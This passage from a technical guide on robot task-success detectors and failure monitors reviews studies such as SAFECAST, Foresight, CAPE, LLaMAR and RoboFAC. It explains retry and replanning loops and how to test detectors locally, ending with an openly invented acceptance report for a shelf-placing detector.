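| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE every time, but with π0 on the real arm (third row), always answering "failure" got a higher F1 score than SAFECAST did at any reported threshold. This is partly a flaw in using F1 when failures are common, because a monitor that stops every run is useless but can still score well. It is also because SAFECAST missed many failures. At the threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, the F1 scores imply that SAFE caught roughly a tenth of π0's failures and SAFECAST roughly a fifth. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST caught at least half.

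More variety in the training data didn't always help. A monitor built from runs with different lighting, table colours and sentence structures generally did worse than one built from runs with extra objects and simple rewordings.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness: the same scene can mean different things at different stages of a job. A mug on the counter is normal before the robot grasps it but a sign of failure after the robot tries to lift it. Foresight uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes its planned movements. A second network converts the sequence of predictions into a failure score. The monitor needs only images and planned movements, so it also works with policies whose hidden states are inaccessible.

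Foresight's advantage was largest on long tasks. On four simulated household tasks that took more than 8,000 steps on average, its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 64% for the best alternative, a version of SAFE. Each monitor used whichever false-alarm setting gave it the best balanced accuracy in testing, so both figures are probably too high. The gap was smaller in ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on that setting, at 76% to 72%.

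The main experiments test a change of policy, but not clutter, lighting or rewording. A monitor trained on runs of the π0.5 policy worked well on a simpler policy called ACT, with a ROC-AUC of 94%. A monitor trained on ACT and tested on π0.5 scored 56%, which is close to guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes misses one toy, picks up the next and then returns for the first, and that a monitor trained only on ACT may treat this recovery as a failure. A builder who updates the robot's policy should therefore test the monitor again.

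### A quiet monitor does not prove completion

If a monitor raises no alarm, the run has not yet looked enough like a failure to cross the alarm threshold. This is also true of a successful run that is only half finished. Even at the end of an attempt, the absence of an alarm may be weak evidence of success. Suppose a skill works 80% of the time and the monitor raises false alarms on 10% of successes but catches only a fifth of failures, as SAFECAST did with π0. If there is no alarm, the chance that the subtask succeeded rises from 80% to just 82%.

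A monitor that detects erratic or unfamiliar behaviour may miss a failure in which the policy does the wrong task but moves normally. In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues told π0 to put a bowl anywhere except on a plate. Its success rate fell from above 90% on the usual task to between 50% and 60%, and they suspect that it often ignored "except" and made the movement it had learned.

A safer rule is to count a subtask as done only if its completion criterion holds and no alarm remains unexplained. For example, the lenient judge from earlier accepts 94% of successes and 40% of failures. Adding a monitor that catches half of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successes would increase the chance of truly finishing a ten-subtask job with unlimited retries from 36% to 58%, if the errors of the judge and monitor are independent. The gain would be smaller if both relied on the same camera.

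In the shelf job, the wrist force could provide evidence independent of the camera. The extra 3 N should disappear as the gripper opens at the shelf. If it disappeared two seconds earlier, the robot probably dropped the tin on the way, and any tin the camera shows on the shelf is probably a different one.

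## Connecting the verdict to retrying, replanning and stopping

A verdict on a subtask is useful only if it changes what the robot does next. When the judge rejects an attempt, the robot can try again, repair the scene and then try again, make a new plan, ask a person or stop. The wrong choice can do more harm than the original failure, so a builder should choose a response to each verdict in advance and limit the number of attempts.

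This loop is one way to do that:

```
tries = 0;  replans = 0
while subtasks remain, and time and money last:
    s = next subtask
    if s can start from the current scene:
        act(s);  tries += 1
        verdict = check(s)          # done, not done, unsure or harm
        for up to 2 new views, while verdict is unsure:
            verdict = check(s)
        if verdict is still unsure:
            verdict = ask a person  # no answer counts as harm
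    else:
        verdict = blocked

    if verdict is done:             accept s;  tries = 0
    else if verdict is harm:        make safe;  ask a person;  stop
    else if verdict is not done and tries < 3:
                                    repair the scene if needed, then retry s
    else if replans < 2:            replan;  replans += 1;  tries = 0
    else:                           make safe;  ask a person;  stop

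make safe;  check every subtask again;  report what holds
```

"Repair" means changing the scene so that the same subtask can work, such as standing a fallen mug upright. "Make safe" means making sure everything can be left as it is, for example by putting down a full cup or switching off a stove. "Replan" means the planner writes a new list of subtasks, which may omit one from the old list. In the shelf job, the robot can give up on the mug and still place the bowl, as long as it reports the mug as not placed. But it can't give up on opening a cupboard if the next object is inside.

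For a job of ten subtasks, the loop allows at most 36 attempts, provided the new plans don't add subtasks. Three tries per subtask are enough with the lenient judge from the earlier calculation, but the strict one requires about five. Having no limit would be a mistake with either judge. Without one, a robot with a perfect judge would never stop trying an impossible subtask. With the strict judge, which accepts 6% of failures, it would make about 17 attempts on average before the judge wrongly accepted one and the loop ended.

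### When the verdict is uncertain

If the judge gives a probability $P$ that the subtask is done, the costs of the possible mistakes determine which probabilities should count as "unsure". Suppose a false completion wastes ten minutes of later work, repeating a finished subtask costs one minute (including the risk of knocking the mug off the shelf), and asking a person costs half a minute. The expected costs in minutes are

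$$\text{move on: } 10(1-P) \qquad \text{repeat: } P \qquad \text{ask: } 0.5$$

Moving on is best when $P$ is above 95%, repeating the subtask is best below 50%, and asking a person is best in between. A second look that takes five seconds is worth trying before asking. If nobody is available to answer, the robot should move on when $P$ is above about 91% and repeat the subtask otherwise.

These thresholds work only if the probabilities are accurate for the robot in question, and RoboJev's became much less accurate on unfamiliar robots.

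### Matching the response to the failure

Retrying makes sense when the failed attempt has left the scene roughly unchanged, but other failures need a different response. The table below is based on engineering judgement, not on experiments comparing the responses.

| After the attempt | Response | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper closed on nothing and the mug hasn't moved | Retry with a slightly different grasp | Repeating the identical movement |
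| The mug is on its side but intact | Stand it up, then retry | Reaching for where it used to be |
| Another object fills the space on the shelf | Replan | Retrying |
| Liquid has spilled | Set the container upright, keep clear of the liquid and ask a person | Pouring again |
| Something has broken | Stop and ask a person | Picking up or driving over the pieces |
| A plug is partly in its socket | Stop pushing, hold still and ask a person | Letting go, or restarting the whole movement |
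| Food is on a hot stove | Turn off the heat, then decide what to do | Deliberating with the heat on |

A robot that freezes or lets go partway through an action may create a hazard. If it freezes while tilting a jug, it keeps pouring, and if it lets go of a half-inserted plug, it may leave live metal exposed. Each skill therefore needs its own way of stopping, which the builder should write before the planner uses the skill.

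Current models don't reliably choose the right response on their own. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study of GPT-6 Astra by SenseTime and several partners, found that the model often struggles to verify physical success, to identify why a task failed and to recover from irreversible failures. Sina Tech's *GPT-6-Astra具身能力遭大考！传统基准拿满分，真机频碰壁* (2026) describes some of the study's cases:

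- While pouring a liquid, Astra knocked over a cup. It stood the cup up, which was a reasonable repair, but then tried to continue pouring, although the spilled liquid was still on the table.
- During an assembly task, a part slipped out of the robot's hand and fell to the floor. Astra judged that it was out of reach and stopped, which was probably right.
- Astra put away a laptop and hung headphones on a stand. It then went back to adjust the headphones, knocked them off and never hung them up again.
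- Astra judged that a mug was hanging on a hook because the handle seemed to overlap the hook in the head camera's view. Another camera showed the mug on the table. When Astra tried to pick it up again, it mistook a closed gripper for a successful grasp.

A second view would have revealed the first error with the mug, and the gripper's width would probably have revealed the other. The headphones example is a reason to leave an accepted subtask alone unless a later check shows that it is no longer complete.

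### What feedback added to early planners

Researchers began connecting verdicts to language-model planners in 2022. An earlier planner, SayCan, chose each step by combining a language model's suggestions with estimates of which skills could work in the current scene, but assumed every step succeeded. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added short text messages to the planner's prompt after each action, some reporting whether the action had succeeded and others listing the objects in view.

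In one experiment, a real robot arm had to finish a stack of three blocks and sort food from condiments. The researchers added random errors of a few millimetres to its movements so it would sometimes fail. The planner without feedback received a list of objects only at the start.

| Feedback after each action | Stacking | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Visible objects | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
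| Success or failure | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The planner didn't retry failed actions when it received no success verdicts, and it left out objects that had been hidden at the start when it received no updated object lists. The verdicts came from simple rules applied to an object detector's output, so this part of the study used no privileged information (facts that a simulator or a person supplies and the robot couldn't find out itself).

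The researchers also tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen. Across 120 trials, SayCan succeeded 30.8% of the time. Adding verdicts from a trained image classifier raised this to 48.7%, and adding object lists as well raised it to 60.4%. A person supplied those lists, so 48.7% better reflects what the robot could do alone. The gains were largest when people deliberately made the skills fail. In those trials, SayCan failed every drawer task, while the version with verdicts completed 44% of them.

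Much of this improvement probably came from extra attempts. Detecting a failure let the planner try again, while the planners without feedback had no explicit way to do so. A comparison with a robot that repeated some actions without checking them could have separated the effect of extra attempts from the effect of detecting failures. It is also unclear how much of Guardian's gain in simulation came from extra attempts.

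In simulation, a description of overall progress helped more than a verdict on the last action. The average success rate over eight block-moving tasks was 38% with object lists alone, 43% with added verdicts on each action, and 51% with a list of the goals achieved so far instead of verdicts. This is probably because a list of goals can show that a finished tower has fallen over. However, both kinds of message came from scripts with access to the simulator.

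Huang and colleagues also found that the planner sometimes ignored the messages and proposed actions on objects that weren't there. A verdict that the planner can ignore doesn't prevent false completions, so in the loop above, ordinary code applies the verdict and calls the planner only when the robot needs a new plan.

### Explaining the failure to the planner

*CAPE*, a system presented by Raman, Cohen and colleagues in 2024, gives a planner the reason an action failed. It focuses on preconditions, the conditions that must hold before an action can start. If a planner tells the robot to put cereal in the pantry when it isn't holding any, CAPE adds "I am not holding cereal" to the prompt and asks for a corrective step. The planner can then tell the robot to pick up the cereal.

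The researchers tested 100 household tasks in seven scenes of the VirtualHome simulator, and six tasks in two scenes with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. People judged whether each plan would accomplish its task. One comparison system, re-sampling, gave the planner no explanation and tried its next most likely actions until one could be carried out.

| Method | Correct plans, VirtualHome | Correct plans, Spot |
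|---|---|---|
| Re-sampling | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| SayCan with perfect precondition checks | 28.9% | 28.3% |
| CAPE, told only that the action failed | 41.1% | 18.3% |
| CAPE, told why | 42.6% | 31.7% |
| CAPE, told why and given examples of corrections | 47.0% | 45.0% |
| The same, with a new rule for choosing actions | 49.6% | 50.0% |

CAPE's advantage came from better replanning, not extra attempts. In VirtualHome, its best version made 1.8 corrections per plan, while re-sampling made 7.7. Telling the planner why an action failed accounted for only part of the gain. It added 1.5 percentage points there, less than the examples or the new rule. It seemed to matter more on Spot, but 12 combinations of task and scene are too few to be sure.

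CAPE checked preconditions against a known state of the environment and assumed that every skill worked perfectly, so its results don't show how well a robot can detect failures. On a real robot, a wrong explanation could lead to a harmful repair. If the robot is holding the cereal but the check reports an empty gripper, a planner that follows the message might have the robot drop the box to pick up another.

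### A module for correcting and a module for verifying

*LLaMAR* (Nayak, Morrison Orozco and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among four modules, each a prompted language or vision-language model. The planner lists subtasks, the actor chooses the robots' next actions, and the corrector explains failed actions and suggests alternatives. The verifier moves each subtask it judges complete to a separate list, so its errors directly produce false or missed completions.

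Two simulated robots worked together on 45 household tasks, such as putting groceries in a fridge, each in five homes. They had at most 30 high-level steps. The researchers compared these versions, all using GPT-4V:

| Modules | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Actor only | 33% |
| Planner, actor and verifier | 45% |
| Planner, actor and corrector, with privileged information from the simulator | 67% |
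| All four, without that information | 66% |

Adding the corrector to the second version raised success from 45% to 66%. Without it, the actor tended to repeat a failed action until it ran out of steps. So most of the gain came from better replanning, which made the attempts more useful without raising the step limit.

The verifier's contribution is harder to determine. The researchers added it together with the planner, so the 12-point rise from 33% to 45% reflects both. No version removes only the verifier without giving the system privileged information in its place. The last two rows are nearly tied, which suggests that the verifier's mistakes do little harm, but directly measuring its true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates would be more convincing.

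Nayak and colleagues describe LLaMAR as independent of simulator feedback, but they note in a footnote that the simulator still reported whether each high-level action had succeeded. This is a substantial advantage because if the simulator correctly reports that the robot has put the lettuce in the fridge, the verifier has little left to check. On a real robot, that report could be wrong.

The design is also expensive because it calls all four models at every decision step. A builder could save money by calling the corrector only after a failed action and the verifier only when an action might have finished a subtask.

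### Checking before the next subtask

A robot can check whether the next subtask can start, instead of whether the last one worked. The system in *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2026) does this with a scene graph, which lists objects, their states and relations such as "mug on counter". It builds the graph from a colour and depth image, then compares it with earlier graphs of scenes that were suitable for the same subtask. If none is similar enough, the system uses a language model to assess whether the difference matters. For example, if a cup is already in the coffee machine, the planner adds steps to remove it before the robot inserts a mug.

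The researchers tested this on RoboFail, a set of 100 simulated scenarios with a built-in failure, and on 150 similar scenarios of their own. The systems that checked at other times came from REFLECT, a different method.

| When the robot checks | RoboFail: success | RoboFail: time | New scenarios: success | New scenarios: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 84 s | 0% | 109 s |
| After the whole job | 64% | 142 s | 59% | 195 s |
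| After each subtask | 68% | 130 s | 67% | 169 s |
| Before each subtask | 72% | 111 s | 79% | 143 s |

On RoboFail, the robot succeeded in about four more scenarios per hundred when it checked before each subtask instead of after, but that difference could be chance. The gain on the new scenarios is more convincing. Checking beforehand clearly saved time on both sets, because the robot can avoid an error instead of undoing it. This matters most for errors it can't undo, such as putting sliced lettuce into a bowl of wine.

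The system seems to benefit from better replanning as well as early detection. When the researchers removed the step in which a language model explains the problem, success fell from 76% to 38%. The system relied on images and depth rather than the simulator's internal state, although simulated images are usually cleaner than real ones.

Every scenario contained a failure, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the system would interrupt a job that was going well. A test with 30 failures recorded on a real arm has the same limitation. GPT-4o recognised 77% of those failures from scene graphs and 57% from images.

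A check of this kind can also catch false completions if the next subtask depends on the one before it. It would detect that a cupboard door was still closed before the robot reached for a pan, but it could miss a fallen mug in the shelf job, where placing the bowl doesn't depend on the mug.

### Reviewing movements before the robot makes them

SenseTime and its partners moved the check even earlier. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for robot arms, GPT-6 Astra reviewed the movements that a VLA proposed and could accept, change or reject them. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the researchers describe this arrangement as costly but effective. Sina Tech gives these figures from their experiments:

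| Arrangement | Success rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Astra sets subgoals and the VLA carries them out | 5.83% | Not given |
| Astra controls the arm alone | 15.83% | 2.6 million |
| The same, choosing one to four steps at a time | 20.00% | 1.1 million |
| Astra reviews the VLA's movements, four at a time | 25.83% | About 2.8 million |
| Astra reviews two at a time, after studying demonstrations | 54.17% | 19.3 million |

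Much of the rise from 5.83% to 25.83% may have come from letting Astra influence the movements at all, rather than from reviewing, because Astra reached 20% without the VLA. The combination added about six percentage points over that version. The figures also don't show how often Astra rejected a bad movement and how often it substituted a better one, so the effects of detection and replanning can't be separated.

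The researchers estimate that a million tokens cost about a dollar. If the token counts are averages per episode, each success costs about $6 when Astra works alone with a flexible number of steps, $11 when it reviews four movements at a time, and $36 in the most successful arrangement. Even the cheapest may be too expensive for a household job.

Extra attempts helped Astra a great deal in simulation. After studying demonstrations, it succeeded in 27.6% of RoboDojo episodes with the usual number of steps and 81.9% with up to ten times as many. On Bench2Dex, which tests robot hands, the same increase in steps raised its success rate from 25.6% to 61.5%. Astra often noticed that an action had failed and tried something else instead of repeating it.

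However, an episode ended as soon as success was verified, presumably by the simulator. If so, Astra didn't have to recognise that it had finished, and it couldn't spoil a finished task by continuing. A robot in a kitchen has no such check to stop it when it succeeds. The researchers also found that real robots couldn't easily succeed more often by taking more steps, because of safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time.

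### Verdicts that come too late

Even a correct verdict can arrive too late to be useful. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that in Nvidia's tests, Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds each time it chose movements directly. A BMW production line allows 37 seconds to load a part, which is enough time for one such decision, or two at most. The π0.5 VLA needs only tens of milliseconds, according to Huxiu's *具身智能，变天了* (2026). Reviewing movements was also expensive in Nvidia's tests. An episode cost $17.72 when Astra reviewed the VLA's movements and about $1.96 when Astra controlled the robot directly.

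The loop limits time and money as well as attempts because delays can add up to hours. Sina Tech reports that putting a pen in a holder took Astra more than four hours and cost $55. Inserting a plug failed in all 11 trials on several real robots. With a limit of ten minutes or two dollars per subtask, the robot would have asked for help long before the pen reached the holder.

The problem is clearest in cooking. In one case, Astra correctly judged that an egg was cooked but didn't turn off the heat in time, and the egg burned. In another, it opened a fridge to put milk away and left the door open for several minutes while it moved fruit. To expose problems like these, the researchers built a prototype test in which the simulated world keeps changing while the model thinks.

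The verdict on the egg was right, but the robot acted on it too slowly, so a more accurate success detector wouldn't have helped. A simple program could turn off the stove at a set time unless the planner extends it, so that a slow answer leaves the egg slightly undercooked instead of burned. The planner could then check the egg with the heat off and cook it longer if necessary. For the fridge, the planner could make "the fridge is closed" a separate subtask to complete before the robot starts on the fruit.

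## Testing a success detector before relying on it

A detector's published accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work in a new kitchen. General models' scores on FailBench varied widely between sources, and fine-tuned detectors often lost their advantage away from their training data. A builder therefore needs a local test, and this order avoids most of the known traps:

1. Record ordinary attempts by the robot, at the site where it will work.
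2. Have people label them without seeing the detector's verdicts.
3. Calculate the true-acceptance rate $a$ and the false-acceptance rate $f$ separately.
4. Compare the detector with trivial rules that ignore the images.
5. Change the conditions and test again.
6. Run whole jobs with and without the detector.

The builder should settle the completion criterion, prompt and threshold before the test, because adjusting them after seeing the results makes the detector look better than it is. *RoboLineage* (2026) wrote each task's success criteria using two trial runs, left those runs out of the results, and changed nothing after scoring began. It also reported false acceptances separately, out of the 194 attempts that experts had rejected.

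### How many failures are enough

If a detector's true false-acceptance rate is $f$, it rejects all $n$ failures in a test with probability $(1-f)^n$. For $f = 0.05$, this probability falls below 5% at $n = 59$. So if a detector rejects all 59 failures in a test, the builder can claim with 95% confidence that $f$ is below 5%. If the detector accepts one failure, the same claim requires a test with 93 failures, and if it accepts two, 124. Claiming that $f$ is below 1% requires 299 failures with no false acceptances.

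Collecting failures can be slow. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time needs about 300 attempts to produce 60 failures, and one that succeeds 95% of the time needs about 1,200. If the builder stages some failures to save time, the detector's results on them should go in a separate row, because staging can introduce extra clues. The starting arrangements should vary too, because 60 drops of the same mug from the same position test the detector much less thoroughly than 60 different failures.

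Many published tests are much smaller. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, tested the detector in their robot system, Thea, on 30 successes, 30 failures and 30 moments in the middle of an attempt. It accepted every success, two of the failures and four of the unfinished attempts. The false-acceptance rate on failures was therefore 6.7%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 22%. With a skill that works 80% of the time and unlimited retries, the earlier formula gives a five-subtask job a 99% chance of being truly done if the rate is 1%, and a 76% chance if it is 22%. The four accepted unfinished attempts are a reason to include such moments in the test if the robot will call the detector before an attempt ends.

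The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) had at most 14 failures per task to learn from on a real robot. It ranked failures above successes 84% of the time, with an interval from 64% to 100%. The operator also stopped failing attempts early, so only about two seconds of each recording came after the failure began. A builder should let the robot continue after a failure for as long as it would in normal use, if this is safe.

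### How good are the labels?

People don't always agree on whether a robot succeeded. In *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second person relabelled 1,000 simulated household attempts and agreed with the first person's labels on 95.4% of them. If the two made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each was wrong about 2.4% of the time.

Even a small share of wrong labels can make an estimate of $f$ far too high. Suppose a test has 800 successes and 200 failures, and the detector accepts 94% of the successes and 2% of the failures. If 2.4% of the labels are wrong, about 19 successes are labelled as failures, and the detector correctly accepts 18 of them. Adding the four real failures it accepts gives 22 acceptances among 214 labelled failures. The measured $f$ is about 10%, five times the true rate.

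The obvious remedy is for another person to review every attempt where the detector and the label disagree, without knowing which gave which answer. This catches most of the 18, but it also favours the detector, because any mistake that the detector shares with the label stays hidden. The reviewer should therefore check a random sample of the agreements as well. *RoboGrade* (2026) gives an idea of what such a sample can turn up. Reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen recordings that nothing had flagged as doubtful, and changed at least one label in 10% of them. (Some of those labels concerned harm or retries, not completion.)

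Raters probably disagree most often about partial successes. In *PACER* (2026), a study of robots taking computers apart, two raters agreed on all 100 cases in a set about success, but on 93 of 100 in a set about near misses. Navasardyan and colleagues left the middle grades of three sources out of FailBench because they were ambiguous. That makes sense for a benchmark with yes-or-no labels, but a robot in a kitchen will still leave mugs halfway over the edge of a shelf. The builder should decide before testing whether a mug left like that counts as done, and keep such cases in the test.

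Using a model to label the attempts saves time, but its labels are less reliable than human ones. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), two people agreed on 92.5% of their annotations, while Gemini's descriptions of what had gone wrong overlapped with the final human descriptions by 82.2%. The two figures may not use the same measure. If Gemini labels the attempts and the detector is also a Gemini model, the labels may share the detector's mistakes.

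Simulators provide exact object positions, but their success rules can still test the wrong thing. In *PROVE*, the simulator's rules accepted 22% of the attempts that people judged failures and rejected 37% of those they judged successes. One rule accepted a mug lying on its side under a coffee dispenser. Another accepted a heat knob that the robot had turned up instead of down, because the knob ended within the "low" range. These errors also affected how policies ranked, with one of four placing second under the simulator's rules but last under the researchers' own judge. People agreed with the judge in 95% of the cases where it and the rules disagreed.

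It also matters when success is judged. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts an attempt as successful if the condition held at any moment, so briefly lifting an object and then dropping it is a success. That may be fine for studying how a policy learns, but a detector tested against such labels would be scored as wrong for correctly detecting the drop.

### Why one accuracy figure can mislead

In *RoboFAC* (2025), Ye, Lu and colleagues present a model trained to explain robot failures and suggest corrections. It has a published accuracy of 80.6% at detecting failures in real recordings. On FailBench's sample of 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, it called all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes failures. Its balanced accuracy was

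$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{30}{30} + \frac{2}{30}\right) = 0.53$$

which is close to guessing. Navasardyan and colleagues explain the gap by the mix of outcomes. The published test had 960 failures and 244 successes. With the same behaviour on that mix, ordinary accuracy would be

$$\frac{960}{1204}\cdot\frac{30}{30} + \frac{244}{1204}\cdot\frac{2}{30} = 0.81$$

The model could get about the published score by calling nearly everything a failure. A program that always answered "failure" would score 0.80. ViFailback's published test has the same weakness. Because 445 of its 500 recordings are failures, always answering "failure" scores 89%.

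Reporting $a$ and $f$ separately reveals this. RoboFAC's false-acceptance rate on the balanced sample was zero, but its true-acceptance rate was under 7%. If a robot used RoboFAC to judge a skill that works 80% of the time, it would need about 19 attempts per subtask, and nearly all of them would repeat finished work.

As with a planner's own claims, the share of a detector's acceptances that are false also depends on how often the robot succeeds. This table uses a detector that accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures, over 1,000 attempts:

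| Robot's success rate | Correct acceptances | False acceptances | Share of acceptances that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 720 | 10 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |

A test with equal numbers of successes and failures gives the 5.3% in the middle row, whatever the robot's real success rate is. The builder should instead measure $a$ and $f$, then calculate the last column for each skill. The builder should recalculate it if a skill gets worse, for example after the gripper's pads wear down.

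### Rules that never see the video

A detector can also score well without using the images much. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026; not the Chen who developed RoboJev) studied assistants that watch a person cook through a head-mounted camera. Every few seconds, the assistant decides whether the current step is finished and whether the person has made a mistake. These assistants guide people rather than robots, but they make much the same decision as a success detector.

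The study scores warnings about mistakes by F1, as *SAFECAST* did for alarms. If $P$ is the share of warnings that match a real mistake and $R$ is the share of mistakes that get a warning, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Chen tried a timer that, in every step, warned of a mistake at 25 seconds and declared the step complete at 30 seconds. It reached an F1 of 0.373 on the Ego-MC-Bench benchmark, while the published systems reached at most 0.27. The timer scores well because a warning counts if it comes within 15 seconds of the mistake, so a warning at 25 seconds matches any mistake between 10 and 40 seconds into the step.

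The timer would work very poorly as an assistant, because it warned about every step that lasted long enough and confirmed none in time. A fair comparison therefore has to include both warnings and confirmations. Chen calculated the best combinations of the two scores that rules could reach without video, and none of the 18 published results on the benchmark beat them.

A paired test removes the advantage of the clock. Chen took two moments from the same recording, each the same number of seconds after its step began. The question was the same for both, but the correct answers were opposite. A model passes if it gives the higher probability of "yes" to the moment where "yes" is correct. Elapsed time alone gets 50% by construction. Over 931 pairs, these were the results:

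| Method | Is the step complete? | Has there been a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 50% | 50% |
| Elapsed time and the step's usual length | 65% | 54% |
| Small general model | 66% | 59% |
| The same model, trained on such pairs | 90–92% | 75–77% |

The untrained model was hardly better at recognising a finished step than a rule based on how long the step usually takes. The trained model clearly used the video, because the share of correct steps it confirmed in time fell from 41% to 13% when Chen swapped in another recording.

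Run length is a similar shortcut for robot failure monitors, and *SAFE* had to control for it. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple step counter alongside an existing monitor, FIPER. On a simulated pushing task, the counter's balanced accuracy was 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER. The counter did well because every failure ran to the 38-step limit, while 94% of successes ended before it raised its alarm. In another experiment with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the counter's score from 0.50 to 0.965.

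However, the counter raises its alarms late. On a score that rewards early alarms, it never did significantly better than FIPER. Comparing runs at the same moment, as in *SAFE*, can also change the results a lot. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), the number of planning steps separated failures from successes perfectly, but using only the first five steps of every run, four detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.63, where 0.50 is guessing.

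For a detector that judges finished attempts, the builder can try three simple baselines, which are always answering "success", always answering "failure", and accepting any attempt that ended before the time limit. The builder can also give the detector images from a different attempt at the same subtask. If $a$ and $f$ barely change after the swap, the detector isn't judging what the images show.

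### Changing the conditions

The next step is to repeat the test under conditions likely to vary in use, such as different lighting, similar-looking objects, a nudged camera or a blocked view. Each condition needs its own examples of failed subtasks, because a good average can hide one condition in which the detector accepts nearly every attempt as a success.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) includes cases that are useful to copy when testing a detector. In one recording, the robot released a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5 still raised its estimate of progress to 100%. In another, three attempts to put flowers in a vase failed before two flowers stayed in, and some models gave credit for each failed attempt. In a third, most models correctly withheld credit when the only camera faced the front of a drawer and couldn't show the object going in,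 but gave it when another camera showed the result. These are single recordings, so they don't show how common each response is.

The wording of the task's goal and success criteria also needs testing. *RoboLineage* found that rephrasing the goal made little difference, but that vague or wrong success criteria led to worse verdicts. A mistake in the criteria may therefore do more harm than an unusually worded instruction.

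### Does the whole job go better?

A detector can pass all of these tests and still not help. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that stop and restart an attempt when they expect it to fail. In simulation with two capable policies, a monitor that caught every failure at the very start would still waste more time than it saved if it also stopped more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the attempts that were going to succeed. A real monitor set to allow 5% false alarms increased the time spent per completed task.

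The reason is that a good robot has many successes to interrupt and few failures to catch. Suppose 10% of attempts fail, stopping one early saves 20 seconds, and interrupting a good attempt costs 90 seconds. The monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\cdot\frac{20}{90} = 2.5\%$$

The limit would be looser if failures broke things or spoiled later subtasks, which this calculation leaves out.

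The comparison with and without the detector should also separate its effect from that of extra attempts. Ye and colleagues did this for RoboFAC's corrections, using a real robot arm on four tasks. Without corrections, the robot succeeded in 30% of trials on the first attempt and 47.5% within five attempts. Success within five attempts rose to 61.25% with RoboFAC's corrections and 50% with corrections from the untuned original model. The robot requested corrections at a fixed point in each attempt, so it didn't depend on RoboFAC to detect the failure. A model that is almost useless for detecting failures may therefore still provide good corrections.

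The reported rates imply about 80 trials per condition, which is too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the rise from 47.5% to 61.25%. Detecting a difference of that size four times out of five would take roughly 200 trials per condition, though larger differences would take fewer.

People should score the final results, because the detector would count a job as successful even when its own false acceptance had spoiled it. In the whole-job tests of Thea, people judged the recordings independently of the system's detector.

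### An acceptance report for an invented detector

ShelfCheck is an invented VLM that judges whether a robot has put a mug, a bowl or a tin on a shelf. All of its results are also invented. Before the test, its builder required $a$ to be at least 85%, and $f$ to be below 5% with 95% confidence.

| Part of the test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Object upright on the shelf, with the gripper open and clear of it for one second |
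| Attempts | 660 ordinary attempts from 60 starting arrangements |
| Labels | Two people agreed on 634 and a third settled 16; 10 stayed unclear, and ShelfCheck accepted none of those |
| Successes accepted | 473 of 520 ($a$ = 91%) |
| Failures accepted | 2 of 130 ($f$ = 1.5%; below 4.8% with 95% confidence) |
| Rule that accepts any attempt under 12 seconds | $a$ = 88%, $f$ = 41% |
| ShelfCheck with images from another attempt | $a$ = 74%, $f$ = 71% |
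| Evening light | Accepted 35 of 40 successes and 0 of 40 failures |
| Another mug already on the shelf | Accepted 28 of 30 successes and 9 of 30 failures |
| Three-object jobs done, no detector | 31 of 60 |
| Three-object jobs done, ShelfCheck, up to three attempts per object | 49 of 60 |
| The same, with a person as the judge | 53 of 60 |

ShelfCheck meets both requirements in the main test, and it clearly uses the images. The evening result is encouraging, but 40 failures are only enough to show that $f$ is below about 7%. ShelfCheck accepted 30% of failures when a second mug was there, which is a real problem.

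Without a detector, the planner reported all 60 jobs as done and was wrong about 29. With ShelfCheck, it was wrong about three, and the robot stopped and asked for help in the other eight unfinished jobs. The earlier formulas predict that about 93% of jobs would be done, but 82% were. Recordings of the three false reports show the robot knocking over an object it had already placed.

The builder approves ShelfCheck for daytime use on a shelf that starts empty, provided it rechecks all three objects before the planner reports the job done. For shelves that already hold a mug, the builder changes the criterion to compare the number of mugs before and after, and will test it on at least 59 new failures. ShelfCheck must reject every one of at least 19 more failures before the builder approves it for evening use. The builder has to repeat the test if the policy, gripper or camera position changes.
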